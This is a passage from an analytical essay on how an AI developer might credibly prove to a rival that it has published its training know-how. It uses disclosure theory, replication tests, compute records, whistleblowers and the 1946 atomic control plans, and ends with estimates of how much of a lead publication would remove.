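However, Milgrom points out that his result depends on the extreme assumption that the customer can verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". For an AI leader, this amounts to assuming that its disclosure is complete, which is what its rival wants to establish. Milgrom suggests relaxing the assumption by making the number of facts uncertain, but does not pursue the idea.

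Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firms' future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), also find that this uncertainty leads managers to disclose only some of their information.

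The product example changes accordingly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the salesman has never tested his product and so has no score to reveal. He cannot prove that he has no score. Salesmen with scores from 5 to 10 still reveal them, but those with scores from 1 to 4 now stay silent. The quality that the customer expects from a silent salesman is

(0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 10) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 4.6

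If a salesman stays silent, the customer values his product at 4.6, so a salesman with a 5 gains by revealing his score and one with a 4 would lose. The salesman with a 1 benefits most from the customer's uncertainty. The salesman who really has no score suffers from it, because she would otherwise value his product at the average of 5.5.

Like Dye's investors, a rival would normally be unable to tell whether anything had been withheld, because nobody outside the leader's laboratory has a list of its secrets. Suppose the rival puts the chance that the leader has kept something at 20%. The rival expects the leader to announce that it has published everything whether or not that is true, so the announcement leaves the chance at 20%. A rule against withholding anything relevant, like those in the atomic plans of 1946, would make a lie a breach of the agreement but would not help anyone detect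 it.

The AI case is harder than Dye's in one respect, because an AI leader has a direct motive to withhold a good method, which is to keep part of its lead. Dye's managers lack that motive, since disclosure would not hurt their companies, yet he still found reasons for them to stay silent.

A rival also should not always treat a refusal to disclose as a sign of guilt. Saddam's officials had a reason unrelated to weapons for refusing inspections, and the Americans drew the wrong conclusion from the refusals. An AI leader might likewise refuse to open a server because it holds customers' data or details of a military system.

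A rival can improve its position by finding out more about what the leader holds. Jung and Kwon observe that when investors learn bad news independently, managers may disclose information to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. Similarly, if a rival had evidence of an unpublished method, a leader with only a small secret might reveal it. Computing records could provide such evidence. If inspectors knew how much compute the leader had used for experiments in the past two years, and the published experiments accounted for only 70% of it, the leader would have to explain the other 30%. This check would miss ideas that needed little compute to test, and a leader could disguise some experiments as ordinary commercial work.

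### The replication test

The leader's own models are another source of evidence. If the leader has published everything it used to build them, outsiders should be able to build a similar model at a similar cost. A replication test would check whether they can.

1. The two sides choose a reference model that the leader has already trained, and agree on a set of tasks to measure its performance.
2. Inspectors establish how much compute the leader used to train it.
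3. A team with no ties to the leader receives the published material. It may also use methods that were already public, but no secret methods of its own.
4. The team trains a series of models of increasing size and records how performance rises with compute.
5. From this series, it estimates how much compute it would need to match the reference model, and confirms the estimate with a full-sized run if it can afford one.
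6. Dividing the team's compute by the leader's gives the unexplained factor.

Suppose the leader trained its model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and outsiders would have needed 12 × 10²⁵ before the publication but need only 3 × 10²⁵ after it. The leader began with a twelvefold advantage. The published material accounts for a factor of 4, which leaves a factor of 3 unexplained. That remaining factor could come from one important secret or from six minor ones with a multiplier of 1.2 each, since 1.2⁶ is about 3. It could also have nothing to do with secrets.

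The second step matters because a leader that was hiding a threefold advantage could falsely claim to have used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the unexplained factor would fall to 1. The inspectors would therefore need chip records or other evidence of the leader's compute that did not depend on its word. The leader also should not train a new reference model for the occasion, because it could deliberately train it badly. A model it has already sold to customers is a better choice, since the leader had commercial reasons to make it good.

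The third step's rule against secret methods prevents another false result. If the outsiders had a secret method with a multiplier of 3, they could match the leader's model even though the leader had withheld something equally valuable. The outsiders would also need comparable training data, because if the leader published its recipe for assembling data but not the dataset, differences in the data might explain some of the gap.

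A successful replication would be good evidence about the methods behind the reference model, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Outsiders may fail because the leader withheld something or because they lack the skill to use what it published. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, which uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. No laboratory Collins studied got one to work from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had built a working one, and some laboratories failed even with such help.

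Some scientists withheld information from competitors, which partly explains these failures. But even scientists who were willing to share could not write down everything a builder needed to know, in part because they did not know all of it themselves. For example, the length of one electrical lead turned out to matter, and a builder could get it right by closely copying a working laser without realising that the length was important.

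AI replicators would start with more information than Collins's laser builders had, because a published program contains every setting its developers chose, including those whose importance they never noticed. The replicators would still have to run the program on different chips, and to recognise and fix the faults that arise when thousands of chips work together. These difficulties might well cause a threefold shortfall.

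Probabilities make the imbalance between success and failure clearer. Take the rival that sees a 20% chance of withholding. Suppose it expects outsiders to fall well short 90% of the time if the leader has withheld something, and 40% of the time if it has withheld nothing, because of their inexperience. If they do fall short, the chance that the leader withheld something rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%

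If they match the leader's model, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 4%

So a match would settle most of the rival's doubts about that model. After a shortfall, the rival would be more suspicious but still think the leader was probably honest.

The testers could reduce the ambiguity by measuring their own skill. They might first try to reproduce a model whose developers had published everything and had no reason to hold anything back. If this took them twice the original compute, inexperience might also explain a factor of 2 in the real test, leaving a factor of only 1.5 unexplained out of the total factor of 3. The leader could also send engineers to help. If the gap then closed, the rival would still not know whether the engineers had passed on skill or a withheld trick, but this would matter much less to the rival if the testers published what they had learned.

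No calculation can settle how small the unexplained factor has to be. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Governments would have to judge an unexplained factor of 1.5 in a similar way, and politicians who disliked the agreement could always object that it was not 1.

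### Secrets that no visible model uses

Even a perfect replication would account only for the methods used in the reference model. The leader might have discovered something better since training it, and could keep that for its next model. It might also have an unreleased model built differently, or a list of failed experiments that would save a rival months of work.

An unused secret gives its owner no immediate advantage. If the leader later released a model that was surprisingly good for the compute used to build it, the rival would have reason to suspect a hidden method and could ask for another test. Repeated tests would therefore make it harder for the leader to keep exploiting a secret in public. They would do less to reassure a rival that feared a single decisive breakthrough, since the leader might need to use the secret only once.

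Harack's proposals could help answer the narrower question of whether the published recipe is the one the leader used. In his scheme, a developer trains a model on hardware that produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that identify the program and data without revealing them, and they would expose any later substitution. The two sides could then take the published code to a data centre they both oversee and check whether it matches the commitments from the original run. This would catch a leader that had published an inferior version of its recipe, even if outsiders lacked the skill to replicate the model.

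The system would work only for models trained after the hardware was in place. Harack expects a robust version to take a few years of research and policymaking. The commitments also cover only computing done on the monitored machines, so they would leave out an idea in a researcher's notebook.

### Asking the people who know

Employees know about ideas that have never been used in a model outsiders can see. Interviews are poor evidence that people have forgotten a method, but they are better at revealing that a leader has withheld one. A single employee who describes an unpublished method can show that the publication was incomplete, and outsiders can test whether the method works without having to decide whether the employee is trustworthy. An algorithmic secret can be as short as a sentence, so a whistleblower would not need to smuggle out any files.

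The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about the withheld method. If each of 50 employees independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five employees it would be about 10%. A leader that meant to cheat would therefore tell as few people as possible, although that would leave fewer people to develop and use the method. Real employees do not decide independently. They may share a loyalty to their company or country, and a state that classified the method could threaten them with prison. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence of full publication in an open society with a large workforce, and almost no evidence where people cannot speak safely.

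Evaluators who work inside a laboratory might see more than an interviewer would. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Among other measures, it called for AI companies to accept embedded outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged to match the commitment.

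The two companies made these promises in a debate about the pace of AI development, but evaluators with the right access could also help verify that a company had published its methods. They could compare the code in daily use with the published version, follow internal discussions of experiments and ask why a team was using an unpublished technique. Over several months they would build up a picture of what the laboratory knew, information that Dye's investors lack. They could still miss a method that a few senior researchers discussed only in private.

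A rival government would also have to believe the evaluators. Beijing might not trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and could reasonably ask to send its own. Beijing's evaluators would then see the company's weights, security arrangements and government work, which would bring back the trade-off that publication had avoided. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor can avoid this trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying, but this works only if both sides trust the monitor to be impartial and keep what it sees secret.

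## Disclosure by stages in the atomic plans of 1946

A leader could publish its know-how in stages, each due once the parties had met an agreed condition, and stop if its rival broke the agreement. American officials planned this kind of disclosure in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson, the second most senior official in the State Department, was preparing the American position and turned to five consultants for help. David Lilienthal, the chairman of a public power agency, led the consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan and became known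 as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would take over all dangerous work, so that no country would own atomic weapons, uranium stocks or the plants that made bomb material. In June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States on the Commission, presented a modified version. The Baruch Plan added punishments for violators that no great power could veto.

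### The two parts of the monopoly

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, has a section on the transition to international control that divides the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. Knowledge ranged from pure theory to the practical details of manufacture, and American officials in 1946 used "know-how" only for the practical part. The facilities included the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the Los Alamos laboratory, and the stocks of raw material, bomb material and finished bombs.

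The United States would eventually lose both parts of its monopoly, but at different speeds. A scientist can pass on theory in a conversation or a note. Moving stockpiles, building plants abroad and training people to run them takes years, and negotiators can set a timetable for it. The early disclosures would not move any bombs or close any plants, and if the effort collapsed halfway, the plants and stockpiles not yet moved would still be on American soil. The consultants therefore expected the country's safety during the transition to depend on "material things", and less and less on secrecy.

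The consultants also assumed that the monopoly would end whatever the United States did, so disclosure would only bring the loss forward. They thought it was generally agreed, though estimates differed, that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. They warned that a country acting in bad faith could use the first disclosures to speed up an atomic arms programme, and said that any workable plan for international control would carry the same risk.

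The United States had two reasons to release information. Delegates to the UN could not negotiate about a technology they did not understand, and the Authority could not control work it did not understand. The consultants feared that if the United States released information too cautiously, the Authority might never come into being. Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse.

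### The four releases

Acheson's covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), dated 17 March, describes at least four points at which the United States would release information.

| Release | When it would fall due | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | While governments debated the proposals | The UN's Atomic Energy Commission, Security Council and General Assembly, and national legislatures | What they needed to judge whether the proposals would work |
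| 2 | When governments had set up the Authority | The Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but no practical know-how or bomb design |
| 3 | When the Authority was ready to take on industrial production | The Authority | The technology and practical know-how of production |
| 4 | When the Authority was ready to take on research into explosives | The Authority | How to construct the bomb |

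The timing of each disclosure would depend on what the recipient was about to do. The Authority would learn how to run a plant when it was ready to run one, and how to build a bomb only when it was ready to study explosives. Governments would negotiate the sequence, and their agreement would also set a minimum pace.

Only the first release came close to publication, since legislatures could hardly debate information that they had to keep secret. The other three would have been private disclosures to the Authority. But Baruch wanted the Authority to recruit its staff internationally as far as possible, and what they learned would have been hard to keep from their governments. The consultants also wrote that once the plan was fully in operation, there would no longer be secrets about atomic energy.

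Acheson and his committee estimated how much the first release might speed up another country's weapons programme. If a country had the industry, scientists and raw materials to develop atomic weapons within five years, the information might shorten that period by as much as a year. Leaving aside Britain and Canada, which had been partners in the wartime work, the committee seriously doubted that any country could manage such an intensive programme. If a country spread its programme over a considerably longer period, the information would make no appreciable difference.

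The consultants were less willing to give a number. They thought releasing theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time, depending on its plans and what it already knew. Theory could help the rival discard unworkable approaches, settle parts of a design, and start several steps at once.

The value of a disclosure depends on what the recipient already knows. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, American scientists early in the Second World War held back a paper showing that carbon, in a form such as graphite, would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows down neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American result might have changed the direction of the German programme. A country that had already measured graphite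 correctly would have gained almost nothing from the same paper.

### Sorting the secrets

To decide what the first release should contain, the consultants used an earlier effort to sort the secrets. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had asked the physicist Richard Tolman to head a committee on declassification. All seven members were scientists, and Oppenheimer was one of them. The consultants worked from a report that they dated to December 1945, although the committee had delivered its first findings on 17 November. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped to run the declassification programme, described its three classes in *Physics Today* in 1950:

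- **Class One** was basic science with little direct use in making bomb material or weapons. The committee recommended releasing it immediately. Examples were fluorine chemistry, the elementary theory of chain reactors and most medical research.
- **Class Two** was information that would benefit the country and its long-term security if released, but that also had a direct bearing on production or military use. Its release was to depend on international events. This class included the nuclear properties of certain isotopes and theories of how efficiently a weapon would explode.
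- **Class Three** was to stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really diminished. It covered weapon design, production figures, stockpiles and key technological achievements.

The consultants compared these classes with what UN delegates would need to know. Many of those facts were already public, and many others were in Class One. The rest made up perhaps a third of the items in Class Two, so the first release needed nothing from Class Three.

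This meant that the United States would give up little in the first step. Tolman's committee had recommended releasing Classes One and Two sooner or later for the country's own benefit, even without an international agreement. In a passage Quist reproduces in *Security Classification of Information*, its members said they were not convinced that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. They accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control would leave the country disastrously weaker in perhaps twenty years. A rival could fairly have objected that the United States was offering to give up what its own scientists wanted to release anyway.

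The consultants also set a demanding standard for the first release. Above all, they wrote, delegates had to know the field well enough to "recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld." This test of completeness applied only to what delegates needed in order to judge the proposals, and the United States would openly withhold the rest until later.

Scientific advisers could have helped delegates somewhat with this, because physics is the same in every country and an expert may notice a gap in an explanation. A Soviet physicist had already noticed a similar gap when he saw that American journals of 1940 and 1941 contained very few articles about the atomic nucleus, and he concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. But he could tell only that something was missing, and an adviser might overlook the absence of a result that nobody expected.

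Delegates could have checked each release more easily against a full list of American secrets. Tolman's committee had drawn up something close to such a list, but advised against circulating it in full even among the officials who would use it, because it gave an overall picture of the project. Manley observed that nobody could accurately define what was to stay secret without revealing too much in the definition. Even an honest leader may therefore have good reason to hide the list that would let others check its disclosure. The consultants faced the same problem, and warned in their report that security had prevented them from setting out all the facts they had considered.

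### The dispute over the order of the steps

In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised the Commission the information it needed for a reasonable understanding of the American proposals. He explicitly made further disclosures depend on the ratification of a treaty. The United States would wait until a system of control, with punishments for violations, was working effectively before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and gave the Authority full information on production.

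Congress added its own condition in the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August. The Act barred the United States from exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective and enforceable international safeguards were in place. A foreign government that met every condition in a treaty would still have had to wait for Congress to vote before receiving this information.

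On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied to Baruch by proposing a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. The signatories would destroy all their stocks within three months, according to a diplomatic cable, *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*. Gromyko also proposed a committee on the exchange of scientific information, covering technological processes, methods of industrial production and sources of raw materials. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a second committee would advise on preventing harmful uses.

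The Soviet plan would have put production methods on the agenda from the start, whereas the Americans meant to keep them until the third release. The committee, however, was only to study an exchange and make recommendations. The United States would also have had to destroy its bombs before any inspection system existed. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, notes that Gromyko's plan gave international bodies no part in inspection or enforcement, so each state would have policed itself.

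The Soviet position later softened. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter in which Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his country seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. These would have operated within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

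Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought the American sequence unfair. In a letter to the president dated 23 July, he complained that other countries had to give up research on atomic weapons and reveal their uranium and thorium at the outset, while the United States would share its knowledge at an unspecified later time. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore reserves, and would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue the game. Wallace thought Americans in the same position would have made a counter-proposal for the record and put their real effort into building a bomb.

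In a letter to Truman, extracts of which one edition prints as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked him to negotiate a treaty with a "definite sequence of events" and asked how it would look to Americans if Russia had the bomb and they did not. When the letter became public in September, a newspaper report, *Wallace Again*, said he wanted an agreement even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up.

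Baruch angrily called Wallace's account "misinformation or complete distortion", according to a note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, which also records that Wallace blamed the deadlock on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" position. Each had a point. Baruch had said in June that the treaty should either fix the stages or lay down how to move from one to the next, so the timing would not have been left entirely to the Americans. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a draft that the Commission debated in December went further and would have let an international commission decide when each stage was complete. But Baruch's speech supports Wallace on the order of the steps. One of the Authority's earliest tasks was to obtain complete information on the world's uranium and thorium, whereas full information on how to produce atomic energy would come only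 once controls were working.

The Americans wanted this sequence because they had more to lose by going first. The Soviet Union could break a ban after signing it, but the United States could not take back a disclosure. Baruch told the Commission that a country needs "more than words" before it gives up a winning weapon, and that simple promises to renounce weapons had failed before. According to another newspaper report, *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, made the same case in July by citing earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

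Disclosure would also give other countries less warning of an attempt to build a bomb. Baruch said that a country starting from nothing might need several years. Once the basic information was generally known and the Authority had built plants in several countries, he said, a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted inspectors and punishments in place before that happened. American military planners also wanted to keep their bombs until late in the process because, as Wellerstein explains, they were counting on atomic weapons to offset the Soviet Union's massive advantage in conventional forces.

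Henry Stimson, Truman's Secretary of War until September 1945, had suggested a more trusting approach. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) proposed a direct offer to Moscow that the United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The United States might also lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use one without the others' consent. Stimson admitted he was gambling on Soviet good faith and might help the Russians get the bomb a little sooner. He thought it more dangerous to negotiate with the bomb on open display, since this would make the Soviets more suspicious and drive them to work harder to build their own.

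A different sequence might not have saved the plan. In December 1946 ten of the Commission's members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked its adoption. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center article quotes Gromyko, forty years later, as certain that Stalin would never have given up the programme. Stalin may have wanted the bomb more than reassurance, so the plan's failure is poor evidence about whether staged disclosure can reassure a rival.

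### How the estimates turned out

In September 1945 Stimson guessed that the Soviet Union might need between four and twenty years to learn the secrets of producing an atomic bomb. It tested its first one on 29 August 1949, just under four years later.

The committee's estimate is harder to judge. Five years from the date of its letter would have ended in March 1951, and a saving of one year would have moved that to March 1950. The Soviet test came seven months earlier. If the five years began in August 1945, when Stalin launched his crash programme, a saving of one year would give August 1949, the month of the test. This match does not confirm the estimate, because the committee did not say when its five years began or claim that the Soviet Union would need five years. The planned releases to the Authority also never took place, although by then the Soviet Union had received a great deal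 of American information by other means.

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Officials expected that releasing selected information would make it easier to keep the most sensitive parts secret, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a web page from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. In the foreword, General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, told readers not to ask for more and threatened severe penalties for anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without authorisation.

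Smyth and Tolman wrote rules for what the official history could include. One test was whether a small group of competent scientists could discover the information within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. According to Quist, this hypothetical group had fifteen people, no more than five of them senior. The rules excluded information about how to construct the bomb, but the history still helped Soviet scientists narrow their search.

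Spies gave the Soviet Union much of what the Smyth Report left out. Klaus Fuchs had passed on the central secret of the fourth release before American officials had designed the first. The Americans did not know this, although they knew about a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which became public in February 1946. Wellerstein writes that Groves was not very worried about the ring because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important. In December 1946 an army codebreaker found a list of Los Alamos scientists in a Soviet cable from 1944. The codebreaking led investigators to Fuchs several years later.

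The United States was therefore bargaining with secrets it had already partly lost. Baruch asked Moscow to accept foreign inspectors, and part of what he offered in return was knowledge, some of which Moscow already had. The Soviet Union still stood to learn much about production, but the offer was worth less to it than the Americans supposed, perhaps much less. An AI developer could likewise overestimate the value of disclosing its training recipes if a rival had already secretly stolen them.

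The consultants were right that facilities mattered. The first Soviet reactor began working on 25 December 1946, and the first Soviet test came two years and eight months later. The Americans had taken about two years and seven months between the same two steps, so the Soviets were no faster at this part of the work despite having Fuchs's description in advance. The description may still have saved time, since Soviet industry was recovering from a devastating war and might have taken longer without it. We can't tell from the history whether any saving was closer to a few months or several years.

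### Kurchatov's lecture at Harwell

Ten years after the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union disclosed secret research without waiting for a treaty. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, visited Britain with the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin. He lectured at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research centre, on Soviet attempts to control nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that releases energy in a hydrogen bomb. Scientists hoped to use fusion to generate electricity. Britain and the United States were working on the same problem, mostly in secret.

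Kurchatov described experiments in which a powerful electric current heated and squeezed a gas. Some produced neutrons, which looked like a sign that the gas had become hot enough for fusion. He explained why Soviet scientists had concluded that the neutrons came from a different process. The lecture disclosed a misleading result as well as a method, which could save another laboratory from the same mistake.

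Kurchatov's hosts were doing similar experiments, so they could compare his results with their own and would have had good reason for suspicion if the two had differed greatly. This made it a favourable case for checking whether published information was true. It was much harder to check whether the information was complete, since Kurchatov did not have to say what else Soviet laboratories had found, and both sides kept their hydrogen bomb designs secret.

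Britain and the United States opened up their own research over the next two years. In January 1958, British scientists published results from ZETA, their large fusion machine. They thought at least some of its neutrons probably came from fusion in the heated gas, but had to withdraw the claim a few months later. They made this error despite Kurchatov's warning about a similar one. By September 1958, when scientists from all three countries presented their work at a UN conference in Geneva, the British and American governments had declassified most research on controlled fusion.

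One rival therefore disclosed its work before the others did, but this does not show that its disclosure was the main cause of theirs. The United States had already acknowledged its fusion programme in 1955, and its scientists wanted more freedom to exchange results. Fusion power was also proving difficult, so there was less to lose by sharing. Kurchatov's lecture made secrecy harder to defend, because there was little point in hiding from the Soviet Union what its own chief atomic scientist had just explained in public. Similarly, when one AI developer publishes a method, other developers gain less by keeping it secret. They would have less reason to disclose it if it gave them a large commercial or military advantage over everyone else.

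### Applying the 1946 plans to AI

The consultants' division between knowledge and facilities also applies to AI, with computing power in place of plants and uranium. A leader could release its methods but keep its chips, which it would still have if the agreement collapsed. Keeping the chips makes the early steps safe for the leader but less reassuring to its rival. In 1946 the Soviet Union could learn a good deal of physics from the Americans and still face an American stockpile. A frightened rival would want to know when the leader's material advantage would end, as well as its secrecy.

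Stages could also make honest withholding easier to recognise. If a leader claimed to have published everything, the discovery of one unpublished method would show that it had lied. It could avoid this by saying in advance that it was keeping certain methods, such as its reinforcement-learning recipes, until a later stage. Negotiators could follow the rule used for the Smyth Report and begin with methods that a small outside team could find within a year, since releasing them would reduce the leader's advantage least. They could also learn from Wallace's complaint by specifying when each release was due and giving neither side the sole right to decide whether a condition had been met.

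The timetable would be much harder to copy. The atomic plans assumed that knowledge would keep its value during years of negotiation and construction, whereas some AI methods give an advantage for only weeks. If a leader agreed to publish each method a year after first using it, a method that gave an advantage for nine months would be out of date when the rival received it. The leader would also keep discovering new methods, so the rival might never catch up even after reading every release.

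A shorter delay would solve that problem but expose the leader to more risk. In 1946 the Americans could begin by disclosing theory because a country that learned it still had to find uranium, build plants and produce bomb material. A rival AI developer that already has chips and engineers might use a published method in its next training run. AI has no obvious equivalent of Class One, meaning a large body of knowledge that is still secret and useful to outsiders but far from the finished product.

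Omissions would also be harder to spot in an AI disclosure than in an atomic one. Several of the scientists who reviewed atomic documents for release told Groves in August 1946 that "the facts of nature" could not stay secret for long. Other physicists could measure the same isotopes and get the same values. An AI training recipe depends partly on general facts about how networks learn, but it also contains many choices that another developer might never need to make. An expert could find a published recipe coherent without suspecting that the leader had a better one.

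*International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from the Baruch Plan that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role in efforts to reach agreement on later technologies. In 1946, secrecy left Americans unsure how far the Soviet programme had advanced and unaware of how much the Soviets had learned from them.

The atomic plans are a weaker precedent for publication as proof. Under the plans, an agency would receive information so that it could run plants and recognise attempts to build bombs, and a present-day agency might need AI know-how for similar reasons. Evidence that the United States had given up its advantage would have come from the transfer of its plants, bomb material and uranium, which inspectors could see and measure, to the Authority. Disclosure was not expected to prove this. The system of control also set the conditions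 for each stage, since each release depended on what the Authority was ready to do. An AI leader that published its methods without such a system would have to find other conditions that both sides could check, such as limits on the rival's own AI development, or else release its secrets and hope for a response, as Kurchatov did.

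## How much of a lead publication would remove

In 1946 Acheson's committee estimated that the first American disclosures might bring another country's bomb forward by up to a year. A similar estimate for AI depends on how much of a developer's lead comes from secret know-how, because publication would not remove an advantage in chips.

### How much of a lead is secret

The most direct evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, in which three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. For each model they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted an equation with four parts:

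score = effect of compute + effect of release date + effect of developer + remainder

The effect of release date captures progress that the whole field shares. The effect of developer, or "secret sauce", measures how much better one company's models score than other companies' models from the same period with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

The equation uses the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so its effects are easy to convert into compute multipliers. Ten times as much compute raises this logarithm by 0.79. A developer whose models score 0.79 higher than expected for their compute and date is therefore doing as well as if it had ten times the compute.

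By this measure, shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 increased compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5. Differences between developers were larger, with DeepSeek's multiplier relative to small developers at 2.3 and Microsoft's at about 60. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

Secrets seemed to matter least for the best models. The top score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start of the period to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end. The top model's training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which was enough to account for the whole improvement. The researchers attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Secrets seemed to matter more for small, cheap models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and company methods contributed about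 as much to that fall as shared progress did.

Publication could remove more of a leader's advantage than the 10–20% suggested by the frontier comparison. That comparison covers two years in which compute grew 5,000-fold, so almost any secret would account for only a small share of the difference. Rivals competing at the same moment are much closer in compute, which makes a secret's share larger. On a logarithmic scale, a secret multiplier of 3 makes up 13% of a 5,000-fold difference but 41% of a 15-fold one.

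The developer effect is also an imperfect measure of secrets. It includes gains from good datasets, skilled engineering, help from stronger "teacher" models, and methods that a company has already published. The compute figures for the large closed models are outside estimates, but the main results hold without them.

Comparisons between particular companies are very imprecise. The paper does not calculate OpenAI's advantage over its Chinese competitors, but its coefficients imply a multiplier of about 4.6 over DeepSeek and 1.5 over Alibaba's Qwen. Using only the larger models from major developers, the same calculation gives 4.2 over DeepSeek and 24 over Qwen.

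The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and include most of today's leading systems. When the researchers added the ten they had data on, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader has 5 times its rival's compute and secret methods with a combined multiplier of 3. Its effective compute, which takes account of both chips and methods, is 15 times the rival's. If the leader published its methods and the rival could use them all, the advantage would fall to 5. The lead in time depends on how quickly effective compute grows:

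lead in months = 12 × log(advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lead is 12 months before publication and about 7 months afterwards.

This assumes that both sides grow at the same steady rate, that the rival has none of the methods already and adopts them immediately, that they work as well at its smaller scale, and that the leader discovers nothing new. All but the first of these assumptions make publication look more effective than it would probably be.

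The 15-fold growth rate is only an illustration, but researchers have estimated its two components. For compute, the research institute Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. It also finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Progress in methods is harder to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. The MIT figure of 7.5 is roughly 3.4-fold a year. But the MIT coefficients show all of that gain arriving by the second of the three periods studied and none in the third, so the figure is weak evidence for a steady rate.

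| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead before publication | Lead after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold (illustration) | 12 months | 7 months |
| 11-fold (4-fold in compute, 2.7-fold in methods) | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7-fold (2.5-fold in compute, 2.7-fold in methods) | 17 months | 10 months |

The second row probably underestimates growth in computing power, because it uses growth in spending as the measure and chips keep getting cheaper. It also applies Anthropic's growth rate to the rival, which may not be able to buy chips as quickly.

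Publication removes about 41% of the lead in every row, because the growth rate cancels out and the share depends only on the two multipliers. The share falls as the gap in compute widens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. With a tenfold gap in compute and the same secret multiplier of 3, publication would remove only about a third of the lead.

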